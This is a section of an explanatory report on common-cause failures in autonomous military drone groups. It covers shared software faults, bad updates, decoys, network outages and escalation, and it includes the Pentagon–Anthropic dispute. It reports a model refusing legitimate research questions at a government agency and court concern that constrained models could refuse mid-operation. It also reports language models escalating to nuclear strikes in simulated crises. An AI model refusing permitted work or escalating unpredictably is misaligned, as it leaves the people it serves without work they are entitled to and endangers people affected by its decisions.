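Real groups have both faults that affect single machines and faults that affect all of them. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often assume that a fixed share of failures will hit all the backup units together. If that share were 10% here, each machine would have a 0.9% chance of erring independently, and all 200 would have a 0.1% chance of erring together. The average would still be two wrong attacks per mission, but about one mission in 1,000 would have 200.

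### Why testing drones one by one misses shared faults

If a unit tests all 200 drones on a range in sunny weather, it has an 87% chance of exposing at least one independent error. But it will miss a shared fault that appears only in heavy snow, no matter how many drones it tests in the sun.

If a dangerous condition occurs on 1% of days, testers would need to test on 299 randomly chosen days to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Deliberately testing a few drones in snow, smoke and darkness costs much less, but the testers have to think of the right condition beforehand. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan all lost their navigation systems as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

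Other faults appear only when many machines operate together. During US Navy tests of drone boats and aircraft in April 2025, the Starlink satellite network struggled with the data needed to control them all. According to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, the Navy attributed this to "multiple-vehicle load" in a safety report, which also described problems with the radios and another network system.

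### Faulty software and bad updates

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. Drifting boats endangered other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says that "over a dozen" boats went idle, so the fault may not have stopped all 30.

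The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, although its own follow-up report criticised Anduril's representatives. In response to press coverage of its tests, the company wrote "We do fail … a lot" and described failure as an unavoidable part of development. A spokesperson called a separate group of failures, reported by Reuters, "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025). That answer is reasonable for a single drone crash but less reassuring for the boats, because a low failure rate per test doesn't measure how many machines one failure can stop.

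The best-known example of a bad update is a civilian one from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. There is no public record of an update doing this to a group of armed drones. But armed forces have good reasons to update their drones often, because the enemy keeps changing its jamming and decoys.

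### Snow, unfamiliar angles and decoys

Bad weather affects every camera in an area. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven targeting system did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Newer software probably does better, but a group of machines still needs to be tested in the weather where it will operate.

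The software may also give no warning when its results are unreliable. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time on images taken from an unfamiliar angle, but reported 90% confidence. A rule that drones may attack only when their software reports 90% confidence would not have stopped those errors.

Enemies will look for such weaknesses. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a test in which eight US marines tried to reach a camera system that engineers had trained to detect people walking. Some somersaulted towards it and two hid under a cardboard box. The system detected none of the eight. Once soldiers discover a trick like this, it works against every drone with the same software until someone updates that software.

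A decoy causes the opposite error by making software detect a target that isn't there. Checking with more drones helps only if they make different mistakes. If three drones vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three run the same program and it misidentifies a dummy tank as real, all three vote wrong. A swarm can also spread the error, because the first drone to misidentify the dummy sends the dummy's position to the rest.

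### Intruders and mistaken commands

Software that lets one person command 200 machines could also let an intruder command them. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers entered the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Operators lost remote contact with 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept running on their own.

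In 2011 malicious software also infected computers at the Nevada base from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. The US Air Force said the infection never threatened control of the aircraft. There is no well-documented public case of an intruder taking over a group of armed drones, but the Viasat attack shows how much damage someone can do through a system designed to manage many devices at once.

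An authorised person can cause similar damage by accident. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in a US Navy test in June 2025 had a safety lock to keep it out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea. Someone on the dock mistakenly released the lock by sending the boat a message, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The software then tried to keep the boat 80 metres from everything around it, including the towboat. The message went to only one boat, but it would have released the lock on every boat in a group if it had been sent to all of them.

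### Satellite and cloud services

In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the Navy's drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Connections had also failed during other tests in the preceding weeks, for reasons that were not immediately clear. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every machine that depends on it loses contact at the same time.

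The company that owns a network can also cut it off deliberately. Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. SpaceX also blocked Russia's unauthorised terminals in 2026. In the Reuters report that Marine Link carried, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, nevertheless said that Starlink's low price and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. Clark is probably right about supply runs that can wait an hour. His argument is much weaker for boats in the middle of an attack, unless they have a second link or instructions for acting safely if they lose the first.

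Cloud computing creates the same dependence. A fault in Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 disrupted thousands of websites and apps for much of a day. If a drone group's central software runs on distant servers, a similar fault could leave the supervisor unable to assign tasks even if the group's radios still work.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A force can also lose a service because of a dispute with its supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from Pentagon systems after a transition period.

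*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) sets out Anthropic's position that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run them. Amodei, the company's chief executive, offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable, and to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

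The Pentagon held that the armed forces should decide, within the law, how to use what they buy, and that a supplier with its own restrictions might fail them when lives depended on it. In a memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that company leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for any exception to their limits. The memo and statement appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

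The evidence in that case contradicted the fear of a remote shutdown. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before use. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This could happen without remote access, because training can make a model refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic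 does, not why", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

The court had some evidence of refusals, since Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. This shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, but it is weaker evidence about the versions Anthropic built for national security users.

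On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Both sides were worried about a common-cause failure. If training makes a model refuse an order, every unit that uses the model may refuse it in the middle of a battle, and a model too unreliable to choose targets would make the same bad choices in every unit. Realistic testing before a war could reveal some problems of both kinds, whichever side is right about who should set the limits.

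The dispute also showed how hard it is to replace an AI supplier. The head of one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times, 2026). Developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

Michael had predicted minimal disruption because the Pentagon was already adding other suppliers (MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*). But the Pentagon confirmed only in October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that it had still been using the model in operations against Iran until the week before (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). No report describes a mission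 that failed because of the change, but the Pentagon had about seven months to make it, far longer than a force would have if it lost a supplier overnight.

### Escalation between automated forces

Two automated forces can escalate a clash even if both respond as designed. Suppose drone groups from rival countries patrol the same stretch of sea, and one drone fires by mistake. Each side's software responds to incoming fire after five seconds with twice as many shots as it received. After 30 seconds, the two groups have fired 127 shots. A commander who needs that long to understand the first report would already face a battle. If each side fired only one shot for each it received, the total would be seven.

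Financial markets provide a real example of programs reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, partly because automated traders kept selling to each other. Prices then largely recovered. A five-second trading pause in one futures market stopped the fall there. Rival armies have no shared exchange to impose a pause, so each would have to build delays into its own software and trust the enemy not to exploit them.

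Many countries fear this kind of escalation. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that 156 countries backed a UN resolution on the risks of an autonomous arms race. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game in which countries around the Pacific had many autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is some evidence of the danger, but a single game can't show how likely it is.

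Researchers have also let language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 simulated crises.

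These results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about retaliation, but they are weak evidence about drone groups. The models played the role of presidents and did not steer aircraft, and a game's design can push players towards war. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but they often chose different individual actions.

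Uncrewed forces may also make escalation less likely, because nobody dies when a drone is lost. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that experts retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Trump had hours to decide, but leaders could lose that time if drone groups return fire within seconds.

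### Loss of manual skill

People who rarely do a job by hand get worse at parts of it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots controlled the aircraft reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A supervisor who takes over a drone also needs to know where it is and recognise when its instruments have failed.

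Skills may fade quickly when people rely on AI. At four medical centres in Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only the periods just before and after the change, so differences between the patients in each period could explain part of the drop.

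Ukrainian pilots still fly by hand every day, so they are unlikely to forget how. Newcomers who learn only the autonomous functions, which can take less than a day, are at greater risk because they have no manual skill to fall back on. The Pentagon staff who lost access to Claude could return to Excel because they already knew how to use it.

### What a group does better

A group can be more reliable than the machines in it. Suppose a crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of failing its mission, and three cheaper drones each have a 20% chance. If any one drone can do the job and their failures are independent, all three will fail on only 0.8% of missions. The Northrop Grumman team at Fort Campbell used this redundancy when it kept 100 vehicles in reserve, and the Raytheon BBN software could send a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery.

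Spare machines do not help against a shared fault. If the three drones also have a 5% chance of failing together, the mission fails 5.8% of the time, slightly more often than with the crewed aircraft. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried a backup navigation computer with the same software as the main one. The same error shut down both computers within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up.

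Software also doesn't get tired, so a drone's detection program works as well in its tenth hour as in its first. But the supervisor who checks its findings becomes less reliable over time. In experiments for the British air force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Running different software on different machines limits how many of them one fault can affect. If half of the 200 drones run one program and half run another, and each program independently has a 1% chance of failing on a mission, a software failure is almost twice as likely as with a single program, but it usually affects 100 drones instead of 200. All 200 would fail together on one mission in 10,000.

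Machines running separately written software would probably still share some failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran every version through a million tests. In 1,255 of those tests, two or more versions failed, far more than chance would explain, because different people made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Products from different companies may also share parts. Bondar reports that American firms made 57% of the processors among the AI-related components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems, and that Russian developers build on a handful of openly available foreign AI models.

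Mixing suppliers also creates problems, because their machines have to communicate with one another. The Japan Times (2025) reports that when one drone boat ran into another that had stalled in the Navy test, the boats came from rival builders. It does not say whether this contributed to the collision.

In a staged launch, the unit sends perhaps ten drones and checks what they do before sending the other 190. If a shared fault appears immediately, it affects ten drones instead of 200. The unit has to pause after the first group, because a slow continuous launch may not leave time for this check. At one drone every three seconds, 200 launches take ten minutes, so if the target is ten minutes away, the last drone takes off just as the first one attacks. But waiting for results also warns the enemy. The evidence for staging comes mainly from ordinary software, where CrowdStrike adopted gradual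 releases after one of its updates failed on many computers at once.

Limits on area and time reduce the harm from any fault, including unforeseen ones. Drones allowed to attack only within one square kilometre for ten minutes cannot destroy a village 5 km away, provided the limits work. A drone that has miscalculated its position may cross the boundary without detecting it.

Timers can fail too. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing landmines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 should have remained. According to the US General Accounting Office (2002), a contractor reported finding almost 2,000 in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors. Forces should therefore check time limits in the field rather than rely on a manufacturer's tests.

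A recall order must be able to reach the machines by a route that does not depend on whatever has failed. At Fort Campbell, the commander could not recall drones that were falling in the wind until the display showed their positions again. The captain of the capsized towboat had no way to stop the drone boat. The Navy's partners later added a physical button to the boats so that a stray message could not start them. The button is a sensible fix because it works without the network, but someone has to press it on every boat.

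Machines can also be designed to stop by themselves when something goes wrong, as the 30 drone boats apparently were. None of them is reported to have attacked or rammed anything, so stopping was safer than carrying on. But the drifting boats were in other vessels' way, and in combat they would have been easy targets.

Fallback crews can rescue only a few machines from a large group. If 200 drones lose their coordinating software with 20 minutes of battery left, and a pilot needs five minutes to land each one, ten pilots can save 40. The other 160 have to land safely by themselves. The F-22 pilots got home in 2007 because every aircraft had its own pilot, an expense that having one person control many machines is supposed to remove.
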